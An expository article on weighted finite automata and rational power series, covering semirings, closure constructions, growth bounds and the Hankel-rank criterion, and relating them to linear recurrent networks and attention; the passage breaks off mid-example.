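# Weighted finite automata and rational power series: which functions from strings to numbers they compute, and which neural sequence models can represent them

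## What a weighted automaton computes

A weighted finite automaton is a finite-state machine with numbers on its arrows. It reads a string one symbol at a time and returns a number, such as a count, a probability or a cost, whereas an ordinary finite automaton returns only yes or no. The mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced these machines in 1961, and the functions they compute are called rational power series. Algebraists studied the machines first, and engineers later used them to build speech recognisers. They matter to machine learning again because some recent language models, the linear recurrent networks, update their memory in much the same way, multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the current input.

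### From accepting to counting

An ordinary finite automaton has finitely many states connected by arrows, each labeled with a symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. Some states are initial and some are final. A path for a string w follows arrows whose symbols spell w, and the automaton accepts w if at least one such path leads from an initial state to a final one.

*Weighted automata*, by Droste and Kuske, begins with a two-state automaton over the alphabet {0, 1}. State p₁ is initial and state p₂ is final. Both have loops on 0 and on 1, and one more transition, on the symbol 1, leads from p₁ to p₂. An accepting path starts in p₁, moves to p₂ on some 1, and stays there until the string ends. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the strings that contain a 1.

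The string 0110 has two accepting paths, because the crossing can happen at either 1. A yes-or-no answer doesn't include this count. We can compute it by giving every arrow weight 1, multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products over all accepting paths. The result is the number of 1s in the string. If we change the weight of the loops on p₂ from 1 to 2, the result is instead the number that the string represents in binary. A path that crosses at a given 1 doubles its weight at each later symbol, so its final weight is the place value of that 1. For 0110, the two paths have weights 4 and 2, which add up to 6.

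In general, each state q has a weight in(q) for starting there and a weight out(q) for stopping there, and each arrow from p to q on the symbol σ has a weight wt(p, σ, q), which is zero if the arrow is missing. A path through the states q₀, q₁, …, q_n that reads w = w₁…w_n has the weight

in(q₀) · wt(q₀, w₁, q₁) · … · wt(q_{n−1}, w_n, q_n) · out(q_n),

and the weight f(w) of the string is the sum of this product over all paths.

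### The same sum as a matrix product

An automaton with d states has d^{n+1} state sequences for a string of length n, so we compute f(w) with matrices instead of listing every sequence. We number the states from 1 to d and put the starting weights in a column vector α and the stopping weights in a column vector β. For each symbol σ, M_σ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from state j to state i.

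Let h_t be the vector whose i-th entry is the total weight of all paths that read the first t symbols and end in state i, with the starting weight included and the stopping weight left out. Before any symbol arrives, h₀ = α. A path of t steps that ends in state i is a path of t − 1 steps that ends in some state j, followed by the arrow from j to i. Hence

h_t(i) = Σ_j M_{w_t}(i, j) · h_{t−1}(j), or in short h_t = M_{w_t} h_{t−1}.

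The one algebraic fact behind this step is the distributive law, which lets the weight of the last arrow come out of the sum over the shorter paths. After the last symbol, each entry still needs its stopping weight, so

f(w) = βᵀ M_{w_n} ⋯ M_{w_1} α.

The last symbol's matrix is on the left because the vectors are columns. Droste and Kuske use row vectors, so their matrices appear in reading order; transposing every matrix turns one form into the other. Either form takes n multiplications of a vector by a matrix, each requiring about d² ordinary multiplications.

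The vector h_t is the state vector, which holds one number for each of the automaton's d states. Mohri (2026) notes in *Rational Transductors* that the graph can be nondeterministic, since many paths may be open at once, but the update of h_t is a deterministic step in a d-dimensional space.

### What "sum over paths" means in other arithmetics

The derivation used addition, multiplication and the distributive law, without subtraction or division. The weights can therefore come from any semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that satisfy the following laws. Addition is associative and commutative and has a neutral element "zero". Multiplication is associative, has a neutral element "one", and distributes over addition from both sides. Zero times anything is zero. Mohri's *Weighted Automata Algorithms* lists the semirings that applications use most. Neural networks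 need the semiring of real numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication.

| Semiring | Addition | Multiplication | Zero, one | f(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean: {0, 1} | or | and | 0, 1 | whether an accepting path exists |
| Real numbers | + | × | 0, 1 | total weight of all paths |
| Tropical: numbers with infinity | minimum | + | +∞, 0 | cost of the cheapest path |

Over the Boolean semiring, a weighted automaton is an ordinary finite automaton. Over the real numbers, it can count paths or add up their probabilities. Over the tropical semiring, the weight of a path is the sum of its arrows' weights, with +∞ for a missing arrow, and adding over paths means taking the minimum, so computing f(w) is a shortest-path problem.

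The two-state machine from above serves for the tropical case too. Let starting in p₁ and stopping in p₂ cost 0. In p₁, reading a 0 costs 1 and reading a 1 costs −1, whether the path loops or crosses, and the loops on p₂ are free. A path that crosses at a given 1 then costs the number of 0s minus the number of 1s up to that point. On 0110 the two paths cost 0 and −1, and the automaton returns −1: among the prefixes that end in a 1, the best one has a surplus of a single 1. (Droste and Kuske give this example with maxima and the signs reversed.)

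Changing the semiring can affect which theorems hold as well as what the weights mean. Rank and matrix inverses depend on subtraction and division, so a theorem about real weights may fail for tropical ones. Weights are rational or real numbers unless stated otherwise.

### Binary value and parity

When a binary number is read from left to right, each new bit b changes the value v of the part already read to 2v + b. The added b means that this update is not a linear map of v alone, but it is linear on the state vector (v, 1), whose second coordinate always equals 1. The matrix M_b with first row (2, b) and second row (0, 1) sends (v, 1) to (2v + b, 1). The empty string has the value 0, so α = (0, 1), and β = (1, 0) picks out v.

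On the string 101 the state vector goes through

(0, 1) → (1, 1) → (2, 1) → (5, 1),

and the output is 5. The machine is again the one with p₁ and p₂. The first coordinate belongs to p₂, whose loops have the weight 2, the second belongs to p₁, and the entry b is the crossing, which is open only on a 1.

The matrices can also be multiplied first. For 101 the product M_1 M_0 M_1 has the rows (8, 5) and (0, 1). For any string w the product has the rows (2^{|w|}, val(w)) and (0, 1), where |w| is the length of w and val(w) its binary value. Multiplying two such matrices gives the rule for a string p followed by a string s:

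val(ps) = 2^{|s|} · val(p) + val(s).

However long p is, this formula depends on it only through one number, v. After n bits, v can be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1, so a machine with two states can produce infinitely many different outputs, and storing its state vector takes about n binary digits.

The second example is parity, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The state vector (1, 0) stands for "even so far" and (0, 1) for "odd so far", so α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1). A 0 leaves the state vector unchanged, so M_0 is the identity matrix. A 1 swaps its two entries, so M_1 has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). On the string 101, the state vector goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), stays there for the 0, and returns to (1, 0), so the output is 0.

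Every deterministic finite automaton, one in which each state has exactly one outgoing arrow per symbol, translates in this way. Each column of a symbol's matrix has a single 1, in the row of the next state. For any string, only one path from the initial state has nonzero weight, so no weights need adding and the result is the same over the Boolean semiring as over the reals. This is not true of the binary-value machine, which over the Boolean semiring computes only whether the string contains a 1.

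### Series, and the paper of 1961

A function from strings to weights has a second notation, as a formal sum over all strings with the weights as coefficients. With a for the bit 0 and b for the bit 1, the binary value becomes

b + ab + 2ba + 3bb + aab + 2aba + 3abb + …

The letters behave like variables that do not commute, since ab and ba are different strings. Nobody evaluates the sum, so convergence does not matter. A series in this sense is any function from strings to weights.

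In the sum S + T of two series, the coefficient of a string w is S(w) + T(w). In the product S · T, it is the sum of S(u) · T(v) over all ways of cutting w into u followed by v. If S gives the empty string the weight 0, the star S∗ = 1 + S + S² + S³ + … is also defined, because only finitely many terms contribute to the coefficient of any one string. A series is rational if it can be built from polynomials, which are series with finitely many nonzero coefficients, using finitely many sums, products and stars. Schützenberger proved in 1961 that a series is rational exactly when some weighted automaton computes it.

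The word "rational" comes from fractions. Reutenauer, in *A survey on noncommutative rational series*, traces the theorem back to one by the logician Stephen Kleene, by which finite automata and regular expressions describe the same sets of strings. Schützenberger noticed that Kleene's star is really an inversion, S∗ = (1 − S)⁻¹, just as in the geometric series. That put Kleene's theorem next to a much older fact about power series in one variable: such a series is a quotient of two polynomials exactly when its coefficients satisfy a linear recurrence. Reutenauer writes the binary value as

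(1 − a − b)⁻¹ · b · (1 − 2a − 2b)⁻¹.

The first factor contains every string with weight 1, the second is a single b, and the last contains every string of length n with weight 2ⁿ. When the product is multiplied out, its terms correspond to the paths of the two-state machine. The expression for the strings with an even number of b's is (1 − a − b(1 − a)⁻¹b)⁻¹. It generates sequences of any number of blocks, where each block is either a single a or a pair of b's with any number of a's between them.

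Fractions were only one starting point for Schützenberger's paper *On the definition of a family of automata*. According to Cori and Perrin (2016), in *Une introduction à la contribution scientifique de Marcel-Paul Schützenberger*, the initial idea was to ask in how many ways a machine recognises an object, instead of whether it does. This multiplicity could then be an integer or a real number that represents a probability. Noncommutative series also appear in Schützenberger's work with Noam Chomsky on formal grammars, as Berstel and Reutenauer (2011) note in *Noncommutative Rational Series with Applications*.

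The theory was connected to probability early on. Suppose a process has d hidden states, and let M_σ(i, j) be the probability that, from state j, it emits σ and moves to state i. If α holds the probabilities of the starting states and every entry of β is 1, then f(w) is the probability that the first |w| symbols emitted are w, summed over all sequences of hidden states.

Speech recognition made heavy use of such models. Mohri, Pereira and Riley, in *Weighted Automata in Text and Speech Processing*, represented recognition tasks with weighted transducers, which are weighted automata whose arrows also carry an output symbol. The tropical semiring is convenient here because, if each weight is the negative logarithm of a probability, adding weights along a path multiplies the probabilities, and the path with the smallest total weight is the most probable. The recogniser then uses only that path,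 whereas the full model would sum the probabilities of all paths. Several standard algorithms for weighted transducers, including those for determinising and minimising them, were developed partly for these applications, decades after the algebra.

### Two kinds of neural layer

A linear recurrent layer takes in a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_n and keeps a state that it updates by

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t.

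The matrix A_t and the vector b_t depend on the current input x_t by the same rule at every step. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as a matrix whose columns each follow this recurrence, and the layer's output is the product of the state and a "query" vector computed from the input. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to each update. Without that function, the steps combine by matrix multiplication, which is associative, so a computer can multiply the matrices for many stretches of the sequence at the same time. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are current designs of this kind that their developers have trained at large scale. A full network stacks such layers, with small nonlinear networks between them that act on each position separately. A one-number state is enough to compute the binary value, with A_t = 2 and b_t equal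 to the current bit, but the match with weighted automata extends well beyond this example.

A softmax attention layer, the central part of a transformer, has no such update. From each input vector it computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, and its output at position t is

y_t = Σ_{j≤t} v_j exp(q_tᵀ k_j) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_tᵀ k_j).

The exponentials are positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so y_t is a weighted average of the values seen so far, with more weight on values whose keys fit the query better. If all keys fit equally well, and the value is 1 for each 1 and 0 for each 0, the output is the share of 1s in the string. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats the numerator and the denominator as two running totals, which makes attention at a single position look like a recurrence. These totals hold for only one query, because the next position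 has a new query that changes every exponential in both sums. The layer in its usual form therefore stores all earlier keys and values, so its memory grows with the string, while the state of a recurrent layer has a fixed number of entries.

Both kinds of layer map strings to numbers once a final linear map reads off the result, so we can ask which functions each can compute exactly. "Exactly" means that one fixed model returns the right value on strings of every length, in exact arithmetic. This is stricter than success on a test set. For example, a lookup table for all strings of up to 20 bits computes parity correctly on those strings but has no entries for longer ones. Exactness is also an idealisation. Mohri notes that the usual 64-bit floating-point format has 53 significant binary digits, so on longer strings the two-state machine for the binary value is exact on paper but must round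 on most hardware. Some functions cannot be computed by a weighted automaton of any size. The test for this is the rank of the function's Hankel matrix, an infinite table of its values.

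## Building a weighted automaton for a given function

The usual way to build a weighted automaton for a function is to write the function in terms of simpler ones, find small automata for those, and combine them. This method works for every function that has an automaton, over any semiring, because every such function can be built from polynomials by sums, products and stars, by the Kleene–Schützenberger theorem of 1961. The product S · T of two series is called their Cauchy product to distinguish it from the pointwise product S(w) · T(w).

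### From an automaton to an expression

For each state q, let A_q be the series that the automaton computes when it starts in q with weight 1. A path from p either stops at once or begins with an arrow, so

A_p = Σ_{σ,q} wt(p, σ, q) σ · A_q + out(p).

This gives one linear equation per state, with series as the unknowns. For the two-state machine that computes the binary value, with a for the bit 0 and b for the bit 1, the equations are

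A₁ = (a + b) A₁ + b A₂ and A₂ = (2a + 2b) A₂ + 1.

Both equations have the form X = RX + T, where R gives the empty string weight 0. Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for X gives X = Rⁿ⁺¹X + (Rⁿ + … + R + 1)T. Every string with a nonzero weight in Rⁿ⁺¹ has at least n + 1 symbols, so the first term contributes nothing to strings of length n or less. Hence X = R∗T. The second equation gives A₂ = (2a + 2b)∗, and the first then gives A₁ = (a + b)∗ b (2a + 2b)∗, which is Reutenauer's product of fractions with stars in place of the inverses. An automaton with more states needs more rounds of the same elimination. Droste and Kuske prove by induction that the coefficients still give the empty string weight 0 at every step, so their stars exist.

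### From an expression to an automaton

A one-state automaton can represent a constant on the empty string, and two states joined by an arrow can represent a single symbol with a weight. The remaining step is to combine automata. Suppose f has a d-state automaton given by α, M_σ and β, and g has a d′-state automaton given by α′, M′_σ and β′. In the table, ε is the empty string, I is the identity matrix, and a semicolon separates the rows of a block matrix.

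| Function | Initial vector | Matrix for σ | Final vector | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum f + g | (α, α′) | [M_σ, 0 ; 0, M′_σ] | (β, β′) | d + d′ |
| Cauchy product f · g | (α, f(ε)α′) | [M_σ, 0 ; α′βᵀM_σ, M′_σ] | (0, β′) | d + d′ |
| Star f∗, if f(ε) = 0 | (α, 1) | [(I + αβᵀ)M_σ, 0 ; 0, 0] | (β, 1) | d + 1 |
| Pointwise product f(w)g(w) | α ⊗ α′ | M_σ ⊗ M′_σ | β ⊗ β′ | d · d′ |
| Reversal: f of the reversed string | β | M_σᵀ | α | d |

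The automaton for the sum runs the two automata side by side. For the Cauchy product, the state vector has two parts, x and y. x runs the automaton for f, so βᵀx equals f(u) after a prefix u. The lower left block then adds f(u)α′ to y, so each cut of the string starts its own run of the automaton for g. All these runs follow the same linear rule, so y can hold their sum.

In the star, the automaton for f restarts in the same way, and the result is a sum over all ways of cutting the string into nonempty pieces. The extra state only gives the empty string its weight of 1. If f(ε) were 1, the star would give the empty string the weight 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is not a real number. The corresponding sum does exist in some other semirings. Mohri notes that in the tropical semiring with nonnegative weights it is always 0, because it is the minimum of 0, c, 2c and so on, where c is f(ε).

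For example, the star of f = a + aa counts the ways to cut a string of a's into pieces of length 1 and 2. The string aaaa can be cut in five ways, and the counts for successive lengths are the Fibonacci numbers. The polynomial f needs three states, so the table gives four for its star. *Commutative algebras of series* (Clemente, 2026) generates the Fibonacci numbers with only two states, which hold two consecutive values. Such savings are rare for sums and Cauchy products. Duchamp, Flouret and colleagues (2006) proved in *Direct and dual laws for automata with multiplicities* that the constructions for these operations give the smallest possible automaton with probability 1 when the real weights of the two input automata are drawn at random from bounded ranges.

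In the pointwise product, ⊗ is the tensor product, so the new state vector contains every product x_i y_j of an entry of one state vector with an entry of the other. Both automata update their entries linearly, so each new product is a linear combination of old ones. Sometimes all d · d′ states are necessary. For example, the function that is 1 on strings of a's of even length and 0 on the others needs two states, and the same function for lengths divisible by three needs three. Their pointwise product is 1 exactly when the length is divisible by six, and it needs six states.

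The tensor construction regroups the weights along two paths, which requires a commutative multiplication. Droste and Kuske give an example where it fails, using sets of strings as weights, union as addition and concatenation as multiplication. A one-state automaton maps each string w to the set {w}, but no automaton maps w to {ww}, the pointwise product of that function with itself.

Reversal also needs commutative weights, because it transposes the formula for f(w). Reversing the binary-value machine gives one that reads the lowest bit first. Its state (p, v) holds the current place value p and the value v of the bits read so far, and reading a bit b changes the state to (2p, v + bp). Reading 110 from the right, the machine goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), (4, 2) and (8, 6), and returns 6.

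To replace each symbol with a fixed string before applying f, we set the symbol's new matrix to the product of the old matrices along that string, which keeps the number of states the same. For example, writing each base-4 digit as two bits turns the binary-value automaton into one for base 4. The digit 3 becomes 11, so its matrix has the rows (4, 3) and (0, 1). We can also define a function by cases on a regular language, because a deterministic automaton can output 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. To return |w|_a if |w|_b is even and 2^{|w|} otherwise, we multiply each function by the matching parity test and add the products. The two functions need 2 states and 1 state, and each parity test needs 2, so the result has 2 · 2 + 1 · 2 = 6 states.

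### Products of counts and patterns

Over the alphabet {a, b}, the state vector (|w|_a, 1) counts a's. Reading an a adds the second entry to the first, and reading a b changes nothing. For the product |w|_a · |w|_b, we take the tensor product of this automaton with the one for b's. Its state vector is (xy, x, y, 1), where x and y are the two counts. An a changes the vector to (xy + y, x + 1, y, 1), and a b changes it to (xy + x, x, y + 1, 1). On the string abb the vector goes through

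(0, 0, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 0, 1) → (1, 1, 1, 1) → (2, 1, 2, 1),

and the output is 1 · 2 = 2. A rank argument shows that no automaton with fewer than four states computes this function. The square |w|_a² is different. The tensor product gives (x², x, x, 1), whose two middle entries always agree, so we can merge them and keep three states. Reading an a then changes (x², x, 1) to (x² + 2x + 1, x + 1, 1).

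To count the occurrences of the pattern ab, we start from the expression (a + b)∗ ab (a + b)∗, which has one term for each place where ab can stand. It describes a chain of three states. The first and last states have loops on both symbols, an a leads from the first to the second, and a b leads from the second to the third. The state vector is (1, e, c), where e is 1 if the last symbol was an a and c is the count so far. An a changes the vector to (1, 1, c), and a b changes it to (1, 0, c + e). On abab it goes through

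(1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 1, 1) → (1, 0, 2).

An automaton that counts the occurrences of a pattern of length m uses a chain of m + 1 states. It counts overlapping occurrences separately, so aaa contains two occurrences of aa.

If we also put loops on the middle state, other symbols may stand between the a and the b. The middle entry then counts the a's so far, and the output is the number of pairs of an a and a later b, which is 3 for abab. This function is an example of a shuffle product, which gives w the sum of f(u)g(v) over all ways of splitting the letters of w into two subsequences u and v. In this example, f gives ab the weight 1 and every other string the weight 0, while g gives every string the weight 1. Duchamp and colleagues show that the shuffle product has the matrices M_σ ⊗ I + I ⊗ M′_σ, so it also takes d · d′ states.

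### The probability of a string

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a loaded one. The fair coin shows a or b with probability 0.5 each, and the loaded one shows a with probability 0.8. The first toss uses the fair coin, and after every toss the person switches coins with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the results. This is a hidden Markov model with two states, and we get each arrow's weight by multiplying the probability of the result by the probability of the move that follows. From the loaded coin, for example, showing an a and keeping the coin has the weight 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. In full,

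M_a has the rows (0.45, 0.08) and (0.05, 0.72),
M_b has the rows (0.45, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.18),

with α = (1, 0) and β = (1, 1). After one a the state vector is (0.45, 0.05). Its entries add up to 0.5, the probability of an a on the first toss. After a second a it is (0.2065, 0.0585), so f(aa) = 0.265. If the second symbol is a b instead, it is (0.2035, 0.0315), so f(ab) = 0.235. The two outputs add up to f(a) = 0.5, as they must. In general, each column of M_a + M_b adds up to 1, so the weights of all strings of a given length also add up to 1.

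The state vector also determines the probability that each coin is in use. After aa, the conditional probability of holding the loaded coin is 0.0585 / 0.265, or about 22 percent. Computing it requires division, which is not one of the operations in the table.

### How fast the output can grow

A bound on growth is the easiest way to show that a function has no automaton over the reals. For each column of each matrix M_σ, add up the absolute values of the entries, and let K be the largest of these sums. Let ‖h‖ be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a vector h. One step multiplies the entry h(j) by column j of the matrix, so the contributions of h(j) to the new vector have absolute values that add up to at most K · |h(j)|. Summing over j gives ‖M_σ h‖ ≤ K‖h‖. After n steps the state vector satisfies ‖h_n‖ ≤ Kⁿ‖α‖, and therefore

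|f(w)| ≤ C · K^{|w|}, where C = ‖α‖ · max_i |β_i|.

For the binary-value machine, K = 2 and C = 1, so the bound on strings of length n is 2ⁿ. The largest value on these strings is 2ⁿ − 1.

The factorial |w|! eventually exceeds every such bound, so no weighted automaton over the reals can compute it. When the length grows from n to n + 1, the factorial is multiplied by n + 1 and the bound only by K. Once n exceeds 2K, the ratio of the factorial to the bound at least doubles with every symbol. The same bound excludes |w|^{|w|} and the double exponential 2^(2^{|w|}). Droste and Kuske use this argument to rule out |w|^{|w|} for natural-number weights. A nonlinear update can produce the double exponential by starting with 2 and squaring it at every symbol. Clemente studies wider classes of automata whose updates may multiply state variables and which can compute both the factorial and the double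 exponential.

### Operations that lead out of the class

Many functions stay well below the growth bound and still have no automaton. For example, no automaton computes 1/(|w| + 1), although its reciprocal |w| + 1 needs only two states. Suppose an automaton with rational weights did compute it, and let D be a common denominator of all its weights. On a string of length n, the output is a sum of products of n + 2 weights, so multiplying it by Dⁿ⁺² gives an integer. Only primes that divide D can therefore divide the denominator of an output in lowest terms. But for any prime p, strings of length p − 1 have the value 1/p, so every prime would have to divide D, which is impossible. Allowing irrational weights doesn't change this, because a series with rational values that has an automaton over a larger field also has one over the rationals, as Reutenauer notes.

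If an automaton for f has at most one accepting path per string, inverting its nonzero weights gives an automaton that returns 1/f(w) wherever f(w) is not zero. Bell and Smertnig (2019), in *Noncommutative rational Pólya series*, proved the converse, which Reutenauer had conjectured 40 years earlier. They showed that if f and its pointwise inverse are both rational, then some automaton for f has at most one accepting path per string. They also showed that when f is rational and its values are rational numbers, such an automaton exists exactly when only finitely many primes divide the numerators and denominators of the nonzero values. The count |w|_a takes every prime as a value, so every automaton for it has more than one accepting path on some strings.

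Replacing every nonzero value with 1 can also turn a rational series into one that is not rational. By a theorem of Schützenberger and Sontag that Droste and Kuske present, if a rational series over the reals takes only finitely many values, then the strings with any given value form a regular language. In a minimal automaton for the series, each entry of the state vector is a fixed linear combination of the outputs on finitely many continuations of the string. Finitely many outputs therefore allow only finitely many state vectors, which can serve as the states of an ordinary finite automaton. The function D(w) = |w|_a − |w|_b has a two-state weighted automaton. Replacing its nonzero values with 1 gives a function that is 0 exactly on the strings with as many a's as b's. These strings do not form a regular language, so the new function is not rational. A finite automaton would reach the same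 state after aⁿ and aᵐ for some n ≠ m, and could not then distinguish aⁿbⁿ from aᵐbⁿ.

The same example settles the absolute value. Consider

|D(wa)| + |D(wb)| − 2|D(w)|.

Appending an a raises D by 1 and appending a b lowers it by 1, so this expression is 2 if D(w) = 0 and 0 otherwise. If |D(w)| had an automaton, replacing β by M_aᵀβ would give one for |D(wa)|. The expression would then be rational with two values, which the theorem rules out. The larger of the two counts has no automaton either, because |D(w)| = 2 max(|w|_a, |w|_b) − |w|. Neither does the smaller, because the two counts add up to |w|.

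### What the semiring changes

Over the tropical semiring, two states are enough to compute the smaller of the number of a's and the number of b's. One state adds 1 for each a and 0 for each b, the other does the reverse, and there are no transitions between them. The automaton returns the smaller of the two path weights. *Pumping lemmas for weighted automata* (Chattopadhyay, Mazowiecki and colleagues, 2020) uses this function as one of its basic examples. If we take maxima instead of minima, the same two states return the larger count. Over the reals, if we replace each weight of 1 with 2 and each weight of 0 with 1, they return 2^{|w|_a} + 2^{|w|_b}. However, *Deciding Unambiguity and Sequentiality starting from a Finitely Ambiguous Max-Plus Automaton* (2007) contains a proof that no automaton with maximum as its addition computes the smaller count.

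Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the outputs of an automaton over the tropical semiring grow at most linearly with the length of the string, whereas over the natural numbers one state with a loop of weight 2 computes 2^{|w|}. With negative logarithms as costs, the tropical automaton for the two coins also returns only the cost of the best path. For aa, that path keeps the fair coin throughout and has weight 0.45² = 0.2025, while the sum over all four paths is 0.265.

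Negative weights allow paths to cancel. On the string ab, the automaton for |w|_a − |w|_b has one accepting path of weight 1 and one of weight −1, so the output is 0. Without negative weights, paths cannot cancel, so a string has a nonzero output exactly when it has an accepting path of nonzero weight. If we drop the weights and keep the arrows, we get an ordinary automaton that accepts the strings with nonzero output, so they form a regular language. The strings that a hidden Markov model can produce therefore form a regular language, whatever its probabilities.

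Some functions with nonnegative values need negative weights. Let D = |w|_a − |w|_b, the number of a's minus the number of b's in w. A three-state automaton with integer weights computes D², using the state vector (D², D, 1). The values of D² are natural numbers, but the strings on which it is nonzero do not form a regular language, so no automaton with nonnegative weights computes it. By contrast, if a function has natural-number values and an automaton with nonnegative rational weights, it does not need fractions, because a theorem of Michel Fliess that Reutenauer cites shows that it also has an automaton with natural-number weights.

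## Deciding whether a function has a weighted automaton

The growth bound and the argument about prime denominators each exclude some functions, but a function can pass both tests and still have no automaton. For real or rational weights there is a criterion that settles every case. It uses the Hankel matrix of f, an infinite table with a row for every string p and a column for every string s, whose entry in row p and column s is f(ps). This is a corner of the table for the binary value:

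| | s = ε | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| p = 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| p = 11 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 15 |

Row 10 is twice row 1 minus row ε, and row 11 is three times row 1 minus twice row ε. If p has the binary value v, the rule val(ps) = 2^{|s|} · val(p) + val(s) makes row p equal to v times row 1 plus (1 − v) times row ε. Every other row is therefore a linear combination of these two, and the table has rank 2. The rank of an infinite table is the largest number of linearly independent rows, which is also the size of its largest invertible square block. If there are invertible blocks of every size, the rank is infinite.

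A field is a semiring with commutative multiplication where we can also subtract, and divide by anything except zero. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) showed that, over a field, f has a weighted automaton exactly when its Hankel matrix has finite rank. That rank is the smallest possible number of states. According to *Hankel Matrices for Weighted Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2015), Carlyle and Paz originally used an equivalent notion called external function rank, and Alan Cobham characterised the functions of rank 1. Such a function multiplies a constant by a fixed weight for each symbol in the string. For example, 2^{|w|} gives every symbol the weight 2.

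### The number of states bounds the rank

Suppose f has an automaton with d states. Write M_w for the product M_{w_n} ⋯ M_{w_1} along a string w. Reading p and then s gives M_s M_p, so

f(ps) = (βᵀ M_s)(M_p α).

The right-hand bracket is the state vector after p, and the left-hand bracket is a row vector that depends only on s. Let A_i(p) and B_i(s) be their i-th entries. Then

f(ps) = A₁(p)B₁(s) + … + A_d(p)B_d(s).

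Every row of the Hankel matrix is thus a linear combination of the d functions B₁, …, B_d, so the rank is at most d.

This calculation also gives a practical way to bound the rank from above. If we can write f(ps) as a sum of r products, each a function of p times a function of s, the rank is at most r. For the product of counts |w|_a · |w|_b, let x and y be the numbers of a's and b's in p, and x′ and y′ those in s. Then f(ps) = (x + x′)(y + y′) = xy + xy′ + yx′ + x′y′, so the rank is at most 4. An invertible 4 × 4 block is enough to show that the rank is also at least 4. With ε, a, b and ab as both prefixes and suffixes, the block has the rows (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 4), and its determinant is 1. The rank is therefore exactly 4, so the four-state automaton for this function is as small as possible.

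### Reading an automaton off the table

For the converse, suppose the rank is r. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, gives a short proof that constructs the automaton, and the version below adapts it to column vectors. Choose prefixes p₁, …, p_r and suffixes s₁, …, s_r such that the block B with entries B(i, j) = f(p_i s_j) is invertible. As the state vector after a string p, take the outputs on the r chosen continuations:

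h(p) = (f(ps₁), …, f(ps_r)).

We need to show that h(pσ) depends linearly on h(p). The rows p₁, …, p_r are independent, and no larger independent set exists, so every row p is a combination of them. There are coefficients c₁, …, c_r, which depend on p, with

f(ps) = c₁ f(p₁s) + … + c_r f(p_r s) for every string s.

Setting s to each of s₁, …, s_r gives h(p) = Bᵀc, where c is the column of coefficients, and hence c = (Bᵀ)⁻¹h(p). The same coefficients must work for the suffixes σs₁, …, σs_r. Let B_σ be the block with entries f(p_i σ s_j). Then h(pσ) = B_σᵀc, and combining the two equations gives h(pσ) = M_σ h(p) with

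M_σ = B_σᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹.

The initial vector is α = h(ε) = (f(s₁), …, f(s_r)). Setting s = ε in the formula for row p gives the output f(p) = βᵀh(p), where β = B⁻¹(f(p₁), …, f(p_r)). If s₁ is the empty string, the first entry of h(p) is f(p), so β is (1, 0, …, 0). The automaton has r states, and by the first half of the proof, no automaton for f can have fewer.

For the binary value, take ε and 1 as both prefixes and suffixes. The three blocks, with semicolons between rows, are

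B = [0, 1 ; 1, 3], B_0 = [0, 1 ; 2, 5] and B_1 = [1, 3 ; 3, 7].

The lower right entry of B_0, for instance, is the value of 101. The determinant of B is −1, its inverse is [−3, 1 ; 1, 0], and B is symmetric, so

M_0 = [0, 2 ; 1, 5] · [−3, 1 ; 1, 0] = [2, 0 ; 2, 1],
M_1 = [1, 3 ; 3, 7] · [−3, 1 ; 1, 0] = [0, 1 ; −2, 3],

with α = (0, 1) and β = (1, 0). On the string 101 the state vector goes through

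(0, 1) → (1, 3) → (2, 5) → (5, 11),

and the output is 5. The second entry is the value that the string would have with another 1 at the end, and 1011 is indeed 11 in binary. After any prefix of value v, the state vector is (v, 2v + 1), whereas the earlier two-state machine had (v, 1). The two hold the same information in different coordinates. However, the new machine has the weight −2, although the old one had only natural numbers as weights.

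In practice it can be convenient to use more prefixes and suffixes than the rank requires. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, call a choice of prefixes and suffixes a complete basis if its block has the full rank r, whatever its size. They factor the block as PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows, and compute each transition matrix with pseudoinverses because P and S need not be square. In the order of multiplication used here, this gives M_σ = (P⁺B_σS⁺)ᵀ, where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. The factorisation is also useful when the entries are estimated from samples.

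### Functions with infinite rank

To prove that f has no automaton, it is enough to find invertible blocks of every size. Rows aⁱ and columns bʲ often work well because the entry f(aⁱbʲ) is easy to write down.

Li and colleagues use the function that is 1 on the strings aⁿbⁿ and 0 on all others as their example of a function without a weighted automaton. The Hankel block with rows aⁱ and columns bʲ, for i and j from 0 to n, is the identity matrix of size n + 1. Its rank grows without limit as n increases, so no weighted automaton over any field computes the function. The block contains only strings of length at most 2n, so an automaton that is correct on all strings up to that length needs at least n + 1 states.

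For max(|w|_a, |w|_b), the entry in row aⁱ and column bʲ is the larger of i and j. The block for i and j from 0 to 3 has the rows

(0, 1, 2, 3), (1, 1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 2, 3), (3, 3, 3, 3).

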